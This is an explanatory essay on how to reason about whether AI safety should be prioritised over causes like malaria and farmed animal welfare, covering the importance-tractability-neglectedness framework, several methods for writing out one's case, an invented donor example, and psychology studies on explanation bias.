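# Writing out the case for and against AI safety as a priority

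## What does it mean to say that AI safety should come first?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, chiefly catastrophes that very powerful systems might cause. It competes with other causes for money and people. A cause here is a broad problem that money or work can go to, such as global health (mostly malaria and other diseases of poor countries) or the welfare of farmed animals. Cause prioritisation means comparing causes to decide where additional money or work would do the most good. Much of its vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with the resources they have and to be impartial among causes.

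Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give away this year. She could send it to a fund for AI safety research, to a charity that hands out bednets against malaria, or to a group that campaigns to get hens out of cages. A statistics student has the first ten years of a career to allot, and could spend them on AI safety research, on disease modelling for a health agency, or on farmed animal policy. Both have heard that AI safety should come first. It is not obvious what they have heard, because people use that sentence for at least five different claims:

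1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. This matters enough to do something about it.
3. It matters more than other problems do.
4. The next dollar or hour does the most good there.
5. This particular person should work on it, or give to it.

Each claim goes beyond the one above it and needs its own premise. However good the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, the student needs further premises to choose a career.

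### Where the steps between the claims can fail

How much a possible disaster matters depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. A large enough asteroid could end civilisation, but most people who accept this do nothing about it, and that is not unreasonable. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores problems by how much good it would do to solve them. It gives finding every risky asteroid a 4 and ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics a 16. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so the second would do a million times as much good, though 80,000 Hours says its scales don't reflect its latest thinking and the exact figure is unreliable. With AI, the outcome people most often have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss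 of humanity's prospects. A student who puts the chance of that at one in ten million can accept that AI could cause it and still go back to disease modelling, unless he gives enormous weight to future generations.

A problem can also matter and still rank below others. Malaria accounted for 2.7% of the world's ill health in the 2013 data that 80,000 Hours uses, and cancer for 8%, but nobody concludes that malaria is unimportant. A vivid account of what malaria does to a child doesn't show how it ranks against other problems, and arguments about AI often describe the danger without making that comparison. The slide deck *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* splits the claim that it is valuable to work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level abilities across the board) into four parts: AGI will more likely than not arrive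 within 50 years; by default it will likely want to cause an existential catastrophe; if it wants to, it will likely succeed; and there are actions available today that make this less likely. If all four are true, the student has a reason to call the work valuable, but not yet a reason to prefer it to work on hens. To rank the two, he would have to weigh the welfare of a hen against that of a human, and present lives against future ones, and people differ widely on both.

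The biggest problem is also not always the best use of the next dollar. "At the margin" means considering the next dollar or hour rather than the total or the average. Ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of global ill health, and only a few research institutes work on preventing its causes. But many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours counts as a major reason against working on it now. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor adds little. Our donor may therefore believe that AI is the gravest danger on Earth and still send her money to bednets, because she thinks nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, or because she thinks AI companies would pay for the useful research anyway. She also has to check that the project addresses her particular worry. Someone who fears AI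 mainly for what armies would do with it does not therefore have a reason to fund research on how models learn from human feedback.

*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter from a doctoral thesis, argues that some problems can be dismissed without studying any particular solution, because they are plainly hopeless, tiny or already well handled. For the rest, it argues, nobody can quantify a cause's priority without having some solution in mind. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" then loosely means that the best known solutions to poverty are more cost-effective than the best known solutions to climate change. This seems right, and it means that "AI safety first" is shorthand for a claim about particular grants and jobs. Someone who cannot name any is not yet in a position to make that claim.

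Which problem should come first also depends on who will work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and it allows up to 4 extra points for personal fit. It also treats a 4-point gap as enough to be reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another. So for a student who would be hopeless at AI research and superb at disease modelling, personal fit could cancel a lead that 80,000 Hours would otherwise consider fairly secure. Fit matters less for a donor, who contributes money rather than skills.

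The reverse inference is no more reliable. Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, observes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that some people work on a research direction because they think it is the most important, and others because it suits them or they enjoy it. So a friend's career in AI safety is rather weak evidence about where the donor's $10,000 would do the most good.

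### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for the claim about the next dollar is a product of three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In words, importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem; tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve; and neglectedness is how little money or work the problem already gets. Cotton-Barratt's version turns each of them into a ratio:

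- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wanted to know. "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. The student can replace the dollar with an hour or a year of work.

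An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. The unit of good is a year of healthy life.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly spending | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Good done by solving all of it | 50 million healthy years | 500 million healthy years |
| Importance (healthy years per 1% solved) | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
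| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra dollar) | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Healthy years per extra dollar | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Suppose Problem B is ten times as large as Problem A but already receives a hundred times as much money, so that an extra dollar does ten times as much good in Problem A. Spending gaps this large do occur. 80,000 Hours has compared about $300 billion a year spent on global health with less than $100 million spent on work against factory farming. These figures are undated and now old, but they give a rough idea of the gap.

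Existing spending matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar goes to poorer ones. The thesis chapter explains this with a curve of good done against resources. Importance sets the curve's maximum height, tractability sets its shape, and neglectedness sets where on it the next dollar starts. If returns were constant, the starting point would make no difference, and anyone who knew the size of the problem and the cost of solving some share of it could ignore neglectedness.

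"Good done" also has to mean good that would not have happened otherwise. Cotton-Barratt notes that when someone declines to work on a research problem, the solution usually arrives later rather than never. On this view, the value of an hour of AI safety research is the value of having the result sooner. That could be a great deal if powerful systems arrive between the earlier date and the later one, and very little if they don't.

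### The main weakness of the formula

Multiplying the scores gives a guess the same weight as a measurement. Researchers can at least estimate current spending from records. Tractability is typically the hardest factor to score, according to 80,000 Hours, because it requires anticipating the future. When progress depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet, as it largely does in AI safety, the score usually rests on a judgement call. A writer who already favours AI safety can, without being dishonest, choose a figure that makes his existing opinion look like the result of a calculation. *ITN 201*, a set of notes on the pitfalls of such estimates, calls this "conclusion-laundering".

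Many errors come from where people draw the boundary of a problem. One mistake is to count the whole future of humanity under importance but only people with "AI safety" in their job titles under neglectedness, leaving out everyone else whose work lowers the same risk. Another is to credit an approach with solving a whole problem when it could solve only part of it. *ITN 201* gives the example of technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which could not bring the risk from rogue AI agents down to about zero, however much of it was done. A third is to define a problem too narrowly. A problem that receives no resources has infinite neglectedness, so anyone can create an apparent top priority by singling out one poor person whom no charity has reached.

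A popular shortcut is to assume that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends this on the premise that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable than normal would then need ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in resources, to make the progress that one doubling makes on a normal problem. Such a problem is already extraordinarily hard to make progress on, so much larger differences in tractability should be rare.

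If a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 in a war zone that no vaccinator can reach, its importance rises about a thousandfold and its neglectedness hardly changes. An estimator who assumes that tractability has fallen by a factor of at most 100 will rate the project at least ten times better, though the money would still vaccinate only the same 100 people. That assumption fails when a problem has no feasible plan for solving it, and many sceptics of AI safety dispute whether such a plan exists there.

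*ITN 201* recommends the formula for comparing narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. AI safety and caged hens are much less alike. 80,000 Hours does not rely on its scores alone. They imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, and it does not believe the differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. The formula is perhaps most useful here for locating a disagreement, because if the donor and a friend fill in the same table, they can see which row they disagree on.

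### Cruxes, inside views, deference and explicit assumptions

A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it, or would at least shift your view a lot, according to *Crux* (Bensinger, Raemon and gjm). *Double Crux* (Sabien) imagines someone who favours school dress codes because he believes they reduce distraction and weaken social divisions. If good evidence shows that dress codes do neither, he may drop his support, in which case those beliefs were cruxes. He may also keep it and discover that he had another reason all along. The donor can test her own beliefs in the same way. Suppose she ranks AI safety first, and a friend persuades her that the chance of catastrophe is 3% and not 10%. If she would still give to the same place, the exact probability is not a crux for her. If she would fund bednets instead on learning that the research fund had run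 out of good projects, then whether the fund has good projects is a crux.

An inside view is the conclusion you reach from your own model of a question, before taking into account what others believe. Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a judgement based on intuition rather than base rates. Deference is believing something because people you trust believe it. The two overlap. A view on when AGI will arrive draws on economics, hardware, politics, deep learning and other fields, and since nobody masters all of these, even a careful inside view includes some deference. For now, the student only needs to be able to tell the premises he could defend himself from those he has taken on trust.

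An explicit assumption is an empirical or moral premise to which the writer has assigned a value, so that anyone can change the value and compare the results. One example is the tractability of Problem A in the table. If we lower it from 0.02 to 0.002, a dollar does as much good in Problem A as in Problem B, and if we lower it further, a dollar does more good in B. Here 0.002 is the break-even value, the value of an assumption at which two options are equally good. A moral premise, such as the weight of a hen's welfare relative to a human's, can also be given a value.

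People write the argument down because gaps are easier to notice on paper than in thought. A student who feels sure that AI is dangerous can easily come to feel sure that he ought to work on it, but writing the argument out shows him whether he has connected the two claims. A donor who writes "AI could kill everyone, so I should give to this fund" has left out at least three premises. Nanda finds that restating an argument in his own words makes it obvious to him where he is confused or deferring. 80,000 Hours reports that making numerical estimates similarly forces people to be explicit about their assumptions and how they fit together, and that a clear layout lets others criticise the reasoning. This is testimony from people who recommend the practice, not experimental evidence, though anyone can easily test it.

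## How do people write the case out?

Published advice on writing out a case ranges from a fifteen-minute exercise to an open-ended cycle of reading and rewriting. Some of it comes from people who had believed for years that AI safety was important before they noticed how little of the argument they could give.

### Marking the gaps

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to students at Stanford, Shlegeris (2020) recalls the argument that convinced him as a teenager: powerful AI would change the world, nobody knew how to give it good goals, and so some people should research the problem. By the time of the talk, he was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, and had realized that the argument left out what else might happen first. If AI were 500 years away and people were going to run scanned human brains on computers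 within 20, there would be no point in working on AI safety now. He had originally missed this objection, though it is obvious once somebody points it out.

His remedy is to write an "end-to-end" story containing every step that must hold for the work to do any good. The writer puts a question mark beside any step they can't yet justify, and notes any step they believe because people they trust believe it. The statistics student might put a question mark beside "research done now will still apply to the systems of ten years' time", and the names of two lecturers beside "such systems will arrive during my career". Shlegeris said in the talk that he himself mostly deferred to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, on which technical problems to work on.

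He explained the method more fully four months later in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), which he posted under his first name, Buck. Mathematicians distinguish a proof, which includes every detail, from a proof sketch, which only indicates why something might be true. In Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof automatically, the keyword "sorry" lets a mathematician leave a step unproved for now. She can begin with one "sorry" for the whole proof, break it into three smaller ones, and replace each with a real proof as she finds it. Shlegeris wants people to know where the sorrys are in their arguments for doing good. Someone who writes "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI) can go on believing it, but now knows what kind of news should change his mind. Shlegeris warns that without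 such marks, people repeat an argument where it doesn't apply or fail to recognise a decisive objection.

The story also has to reach all the way to a good outcome. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how her project would make powerful systems easier to align if it went as well as possible, and she said she hadn't really thought about it. The donor can ask a fund the same question before she gives it money.

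At the end of his talk Shlegeris estimated his confidence in each of five steps, assuming the earlier ones held, at 95%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 50%. The product is about 14%, somewhat lower than his enthusiasm for his work would have suggested. One reader asked what this was a 14% chance of. It could be the chance that his research directly prevents a catastrophe, or the very different chance that he would choose the same job again with hindsight. Another reader replied that safety research also does good by training future researchers and earning the trust of the people who build AI, in which case the last three steps need not hold. Multiplying the estimates leaves out any benefit that doesn't depend on every step, and the product falls each time the writer splits off another uncertain step. The 14% is therefore of little use as an overall judgment. The separate estimates are more useful because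 they show that he doubted his own line of research more than the importance of AI.

For questions about real life, Shlegeris often prefers weighing many small arguments to building a chain of them. This lets him change his view of any one argument quickly while his general outlook shifts slowly. A donor who works this way would list considerations and wouldn't expect any single one to settle her decision.

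### Writing against the clock

Nanda suggests a simpler exercise. Open a blank document, set a timer for one hour, and write out your case for why AI safety is the most important problem to work on. When you run out of things to say, go back over the text and question whatever seems confusing or dubious. Then write down every counterargument you can think of, and repeat. He asks people to spend the full hour, and this is probably the most useful part of the instruction, because most people will have written down everything they have heard long before the hour is up. (The exercise asks for reasons why AI safety comes first and not whether it does, a difference in wording that the next section takes up.)

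In *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* he shows what to do with a claim once it is on the page. He starts from the four claims about AGI given earlier and expands individual ones, which he calls zooming in. The first of the four is that AGI will more likely than not arrive within 50 years. Zooming in gives three narrower claims:

- An arbitrarily good language model would have human-level intelligence.
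- Current techniques will keep improving as developers add computing power and data.
- There will be enough computing power to get there by 2070.

These narrower claims are easier to dispute than the original. A critic can accept the second and third and still deny that a perfect predictor of text could do everything a person can. The narrower claims also have gaps, as Nanda expects. He thinks zooming in can be repeated for as long as it seems worthwhile, and does not expect anyone to eliminate every gap.

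He also attacks the claims one at a time. Against the second of the four, that AGI would by default want to cause a catastrophe, he lists four objections: nobody has an economic incentive to build a dangerous system; smaller accidents will give warning; alignment will turn out to be easy; and AGI will not be the kind of thing that wants anything. Attaching each objection to a particular claim lets the writer see how much it would damage the argument. If AGI doesn't want anything, the second claim is false as worded, though people could still use such a system to do great harm. If smaller accidents give warning, the claim may still be true, but people are more likely to respond in time. The slides allow five minutes for splitting up a claim and fifteen for improving the result.

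A still shorter exercise allows fifteen minutes in total, timed with a clock. Its inventor had rambled when asked about existential risk and AI in a fifteen-minute interview, and wanted to see how other people would do. Participants may use jargon and mention their premises without defending them, but they should write before reading anyone else's attempt. Fifteen minutes is enough to find out which argument comes to mind first, but hardly enough to compare AI safety with work on malaria. Participants who spend the whole time on how AI could go wrong learn that they don't have a comparison ready.

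Nanda says that his hour of writing is not all that anyone should do. He also recommends talking to researchers, doing some research, and sending people a written summary of a conversation so that they can correct it. In the long term, he suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on such questions, or more when a career choice is near. He compares forming an inside view to doing a doctorate, which takes years and usually concerns an easier question than whether AGI threatens humanity's existence. An hour of writing will give the student a list of questions, and he may have to choose a job before he has answered them.

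### Karnofsky's eight steps

Holden Karnofsky, who devised the first version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, uses writing to direct months of investigation. Karnofsky, in *Learning By Writing* (2022), lists eight steps:

1. Pick a topic.
2. Read about it or discuss it with others, a little.
3. Explain and defend your current, very premature hypothesis, in writing or in conversation.
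4. Find and list the weaknesses in your case.
5. Pick a subquestion, and read or discuss more.
6. Revise the claim, or switch sides.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times.
8. Get feedback on a draft from others, and use it to keep repeating steps 3 to 6.

He chooses topics by looking for claims that might be true and would be important if they were. His example is the claim that human history is a story of life getting gradually and consistently better. In step 2 he reads only the one to three most prominent pieces that defend the claim, attack it or review the evidence. For this claim, he read the relevant parts of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for critics who responded directly to them. He skipped the passages on why life had improved because he first wanted to know whether it had.

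He then wrote down a bold version of his hypothesis, that life has got better throughout history. He added that the best data cover the last few hundred years, and that although some people claim hunter-gatherers lived well, there is no evidence for this and the available evidence shows they were very violent. He knew he had not read enough to justify this opinion. At this stage the hypothesis serves to raise questions, and he says that defending it aggressively generally fails almost at once.

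The first weakness he listed was that all his charts came from books that might be biased, so he ought to look for charts that showed the opposite. The critics of the violence claim had seemed vague to him, but he had only skimmed their work. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest.

Karnofsky writes down his claim before he studies both sides thoroughly. Many people would study first, but he thinks they would never finish. The question "Has life got better?", for example, splits into a separate question for each measure of quality of life and each period of history, all with their own literature. Once he had written his claim down, he could see that it already rested on a great many charts for recent centuries, so studying another one closely would change little. His claim was weaker for earlier periods, so he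 focused his reading there. In step 5, he looks for the passages most likely to change his mind and reads them carefully, often several times, but seldom reads a whole book.

In step 6, the unusual one, Karnofsky often reverses his hypothesis because he feels uneasy defending it, before anything has convinced him that it is wrong. In the example, he wrote that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had ruined this, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. He then tried to build the best argument for that view. He now thinks both versions are wrong. After several more rounds, he concluded that hunter-gatherers probably did not have good gender relations, though the evidence is far from conclusive. He also concluded that they were violent, but that violence probably grew worse after agriculture arrived and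 only later declined, an idea that was in neither of his first two drafts. After that, he returned to the original question about the whole of history.

He says he gets further by noticing how he feels about the best arguments for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start. But a person who badly wants AI safety to come first may feel better about the arguments for it because of that wish. A later section describes experiments on arguing both sides, which are relevant to whether the exercise corrects for this.

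Step 8 starts when he can no longer easily find problems with his own hypothesis. He shows the draft to people he knows, then to experts and the public, to see whether they can find any. When he publishes, he is claiming only that he can't easily find more problems himself, not that the result is right.

He admits that this process has drawbacks. He regularly finishes reading thinking he knows his view, then starts to write and discovers that he doesn't. Every subquestion could take a lifetime to investigate. He keeps having to decide whether to investigate a difficult point or reword his claim so that he no longer needs it, and after a long investigation he often finds that most of the work was unnecessary. He can't predict when a project will end, and half the time he arrives at what the experts or most other people already thought. But he believes that this way he remembers his reasons,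 whereas people who only read a lot tend to retain little.

This is far too much work for the donor's $10,000 gift, unless she expects to give that much every year. The student has more at stake because he is deciding how to spend ten years. But he is also most at risk from a process with no predictable end, so it would help him to set a date by which he will act on whatever draft he has.

### Putting both sides on one page

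Unlike these procedures, "steelman solitaire" requires the writer to answer the objections to his objections. The method was published by Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities. To steelman a view is to present it in its strongest form. The writer enters a claim in an outlining program, puts the strongest counterargument beneath it as an indented bullet, then the strongest reply beneath that, and so on. He gives each argument a short name, and when one fails, he marks it as resolved and notes which argument defeated it. Charity Entrepreneurship advises starting with the objections most likely to defeat a position quickly, which saves time on the rest.

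The post's example is organic food. A sceptic may think that people buy it only because they confuse natural with good. The steelman is that a monopoly on seeds would be dangerous and that buying organic food resists it. The next reply might be that no such monopoly exists. As the post concedes, most buyers of organic food probably don't have the monopoly argument in mind, so the method is better for finding out what is true than for finding out what other people think. A student who steelmans the case for bednets on his own may likewise produce an argument that nobody at a malaria charity would recognise.

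Published cases that argue both sides are useful as models. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* takes a few minutes to read. It opens with the question of whether people who want to reduce suffering over the long term should make AI a top priority, followed by sections headed "Pro" and "Con" and a conclusion.

The case for prioritising AI safety starts from the claim that AI could soon reshape the world in a way no ordinary tool has. It could let harmful values dominate permanently, either because some group uses AI to entrench its power or because humans lose control altogether. Even if neither happens, AI could cause vast suffering, for example through war, larger factory farms or artificial minds that can suffer. People may be able to influence this now. As evidence of urgency, the Center cites the increasing range of tasks that AI systems can handle.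 It also cites work by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which suggests that the length of the tasks these systems can complete is growing exponentially.

The case against consists of several arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others. Present methods may not lead to AGI. If they do, AI may still spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. If it spreads fast, commercial and strategic pressures may be too strong for a small group of altruists to change its course. So many people already pay attention to AI that extra effort may also add little. Even if altruists could change the course of AI development, they might not know what to ask for, because regulation, technical alignment and a pause could each have bad side effects.

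The layers are worth copying. A sceptic who relies only on the first has no argument left if AI progresses quickly, but one who relies on the last can accept every forecast in the "Pro" section. However, the form doesn't make the two sides answer each other. The supporters' claim that there is now a real chance to steer AI directly conflicts with the sceptics' claim that a few altruists can't do much, yet the two appear several paragraphs apart, with nothing to help the reader decide between them. In steelman solitaire, the writer would put the second claim under the first and then have to reply to it.

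The Center also gives no probabilities and doesn't name the other causes that AI might displace. It concludes that a "reasonable middle ground" would be to take AI seriously without letting it dominate, and to favour work that is useful in many possible futures, such as building up a field or studying neglected topics like artificial suffering. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the fact that both sides have serious arguments. If the sceptics are right that altruists can't influence AI, a moderate effort is wasted, and if the supporters are right, it may be much too little. The donor would still have to decide how much of her $10,000 should go to AI.

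### What difference does the choice of procedure make?

| Procedure | Time | Order | Reading | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | None set | Whole chain first, gaps filled later | None prescribed; the marks show what is missing | None; marked gaps may remain |
| Nanda | One hour | Case, doubts, counterarguments, repeat | Outside the hour, alongside conversations | The timer |
| Fifteen-minute exercise | Fifteen minutes | Case only | Other people's attempts, afterwards | The timer |
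| Karnofsky | Unpredictable | Claim, weaknesses, reading, revision or reversal | One to three prominent pieces first, then whatever could change the claim | He can't easily find more problems, even after feedback |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | None set | Argument, counterargument, reply, and so on | None prescribed | Nothing left to add, or the writer is convinced |

The stopping points deserve more suspicion than they usually get. "Until you are convinced" will end the game early for anyone who was nearly convinced at the start, and on his own side. "I can't easily find more problems" is better, but it depends on how good the writer is at finding them, and a newcomer to AI safety isn't very good at it. A timer has nothing to do with the state of the argument, so at least the writer can't choose to stop when his side happens to be ahead.

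A writer who drafts before reading learns what he thinks and can spend his reading time where it matters, but he may also spend an evening refuting an argument that specialists gave up long ago. Karnofsky's compromise of reading a few prominent pieces from each side looks sensible and takes only a day or two.

The evidence for all five procedures is testimony from people who use or recommend them, and at least one person who tried writing reported a different experience. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), a data scientist in Finland describes reading two books on the subject, taking a course, and still having no coherent opinion. She wrote at length to find out why. One reason was that she had no idea why other people believed in the danger, which made it hard to discuss with them. She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, so she didn't really want to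 make up her mind. Charity Entrepreneurship recommends arguing alone because there is nobody to lose face to, but her fear persisted when she was alone. Writing did help her identify the obstacle, and she decided to have safer and more personal conversations to get past it.

### An illustration: the donor's three drafts

This example and its figures are invented. A donor has $10,000 to give and an evening to write out the case. She follows Karnofsky in starting with a bold claim and Shlegeris in marking what she can't justify.

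> *First claim.* The money should go to the AI safety fund. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do any intellectual work, and will probably succeed within 20 years (deferring to people in the industry). Nobody knows how to make such systems safe (?). If one escapes human control, everyone could die. Malaria will never kill everyone, so even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI is worth more than bednets.

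Reading this over, she lists the weaknesses:

- "Even a tiny reduction" has no number attached, and the conclusion depends on it.
- She has compared the whole of the AI problem with malaria, when she should compare what $10,000 would do in each.
- If nobody knows how to make AI safe, that may be a reason to doubt that the fund's research will work.
- She hasn't asked whether someone else would pay for the same projects.
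- People in the industry may have reasons to exaggerate how fast it is moving.

She could spend the rest of the year on the last point. But her view would be the same if the systems were 30 years away, so she leaves that point and considers the opposite claim.

> *Flipped claim.* The money should go to bednets. Researchers can count the children who survive because of them, and nobody can point to a catastrophe that an AI safety grant prevented. The case for the fund depends on multiplying an enormous loss by a made-up probability. AI companies have plenty of money and don't want to kill their customers, so they will pay for any safety research that works.

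The argument about the companies doesn't persuade her even as she writes it. A company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster that affects everyone, so it may spend too little on preventing one. The argument about made-up probabilities troubles her more, and she tries to work out how large the probability would have to be for AI safety to be a priority.

Suppose that $10,000 worth of bednets saves two lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If a donor counts only people alive today, her $10,000 gift to an AI safety fund does as much good as bednets when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 4 billion. Now suppose that another $10 billion of research would lower that chance by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. Her gift is a millionth of that sum, so it would lower the chance by one in 100 million, 40 times the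 break-even value. The fund then does more good than bednets unless the research is less than a fortieth as effective as she assumed.

> *Revised claim.* The money should go to the AI safety fund if the fund can name a good project that would otherwise go unfunded. This assumes $10 billion of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points (?), and that the next dollar would achieve about as much as the average one (?). If either assumption looks wrong after a conversation with someone who has evaluated such grants, the money should go to bednets.

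This is less stirring than the first draft, and she can see from it whom to talk to next. She also notices that none of her drafts mention caged hens, the third option she started with. When she flipped her claim, she chose bednets because they were the alternative she already had in mind, so her next draft will have to argue for the hens.

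## Does asking whether, not why, change the answer?

Suppose someone asks the statistics student, "Why is AI safety the most important problem?" He can answer if he thinks it is, but if he doubts it, he can only object to the question. A why-question takes a claim as true and asks for reasons. Philosophers of language call that claim the question's presupposition. A whether-question, such as "Is AI safety the most important problem?", leaves open whether the claim is true.

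Presuppositions are easy to overlook because they remain even when a sentence is negated. A student who says "I don't know why AI safety is the most important problem" still implies that it is the most important problem. Explanations can also convey unargued claims. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, observe that someone who hears "E because C" may learn that both C and E occurred, and not only that one caused the other. A newcomer who hears "AI safety is neglected because most people find it strange" can therefore learn that it is neglected without noticing that the speaker gave no evidence of this.

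Advice on writing out the case often asks why rather than whether. In his one-hour exercise, Nanda asks for "your case for why AI Safety is the most important problem to work on". *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk, something's wrong* recommends writing an argument, without references, for why AI poses an existential risk. The interview question behind the fifteen-minute exercise was why the interviewee believed in existential risk. That is slightly different, because it presupposes only that he believed in it, not that he was right.

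Nanda also presumes less than someone who simply asks why. People can write a case for a view they don't hold, and he tells them to write down the counterarguments too. Elsewhere in the post he asks the whether-question directly, describing the issue as "is AI Safety a problem at all". Karnofsky separated whether from why more strictly when he put off reading about why life had improved until he knew whether it had.

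### What happens to people who explain a claim?

The relevant experiments mostly compare people who explained a claim with people who didn't. They don't compare the words "why" and "whether", so they support the advice only indirectly.

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and three colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that those who explained an event still came to think the patient more likely to do it, and calls this the first demonstration of "explanation bias". Of all the experiments, this one is closest to spending an hour writing out a case in a blank document, because the participants received no evidence that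 the event would happen and only wrote down how it could.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied what happens to a belief people have explained when its evidence is discredited. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered a test of willingness to take risks. For half the students the successful man was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. Each student wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the information was fictitious, that chance had determined which version they saw, and that the experimenters didn't know the true relationship. Another ten students, the control group, saw no evidence and wrote no explanation.

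Everyone then estimated what percentage of a successful firefighter's answers would be risky, and did the same for an unsuccessful one. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means the students associated risk-taking with success.

| What the students had explained | Did not learn that the cases were fictitious | Learned that they were |
|---|---|---|
| Why risk-takers succeed | 51.8 | 36.0 |
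| Why risk-takers fail | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Difference between the two groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

If the students who learned the truth had gone back to their original opinions, the 37.3 in the last column would have been about zero. More than half of the difference survived. About 70% survived on two other measures, predictions about new trainees and about new test questions. Anderson and his co-authors write that discrediting the evidence had "only a minimal impact", which is too strong, since it removed over 40% of the difference in the table. The control group's figure was 25.5, so students already tended to think that good firefighters take risks. Those who had explained the opposite stayed further from that figure than those who had explained what most people already believed. This is only weak evidence that the exercise can move people who start out leaning the other way, because the control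 group had just ten students.

All 60 students wrote an explanation, so this experiment can't show that writing made the belief persist. Reading two vivid cases might have been enough. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues therefore had only some participants write an explanation, and concluded that explaining caused part of the persistence.

### Why does explaining have this effect?

One account is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples and arguments come to mind. After an hour of writing about how AI could escape human control, the student can easily recall arguments that it could, but few that it couldn't. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event, without explaining it, is enough to make it seem more likely. His first experiment, with 97 undergraduates, concerned Jimmy Carter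 winning the presidential election. Hirt and Markman count it among the studies that found the effect. If Carroll is right, a student who spends an afternoon with a vivid story about an AI takeover may then think a takeover more likely, even if the story contains no argument.

Derek Koehler, who reviewed this research in 1991, proposed a different account. To explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, look for more evidence that supports it, and neglect to ask how well the evidence fits other claims. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it.

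If Koehler is right, changing the word at the top of the page achieves little by itself. A student who writes "Is AI safety the most important problem?" and then spends an hour listing reasons for "yes" has done almost the same thing as one who wrote "why". The whether-form helps only if it leads him to spend some of the hour on the answer "no". (The next section discusses what arguing the other side does.)

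### Looking only where the answer is likely to be yes

Having a claim in mind also affects where people look for evidence. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them each time that their numbers fitted, and they grew confident. But the rule was only that the numbers had to increase. To find this out, they needed to try a set that they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 10.

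In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called this habit a positive test strategy, meaning that people examine the cases in which they expect their claim to hold. They argued that it is often sensible and not simply a wish for confirmation. Someone who guessed "any increasing numbers" when the rule was "numbers that go up by two" would soon have proposed a set that didn't fit the rule. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because then every case that fits the guess also fits the rule.

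Suppose the student guesses that AI safety grants do an exceptional amount of good, and he investigates twenty of them. He will find out if they are bad. But if they are good, he will feel confirmed even though he hasn't looked at grants for fighting malaria or helping caged hens, which might be just as good. Whether AI safety should come first depends on how it compares with other causes, and he can't learn that by reading only about AI.

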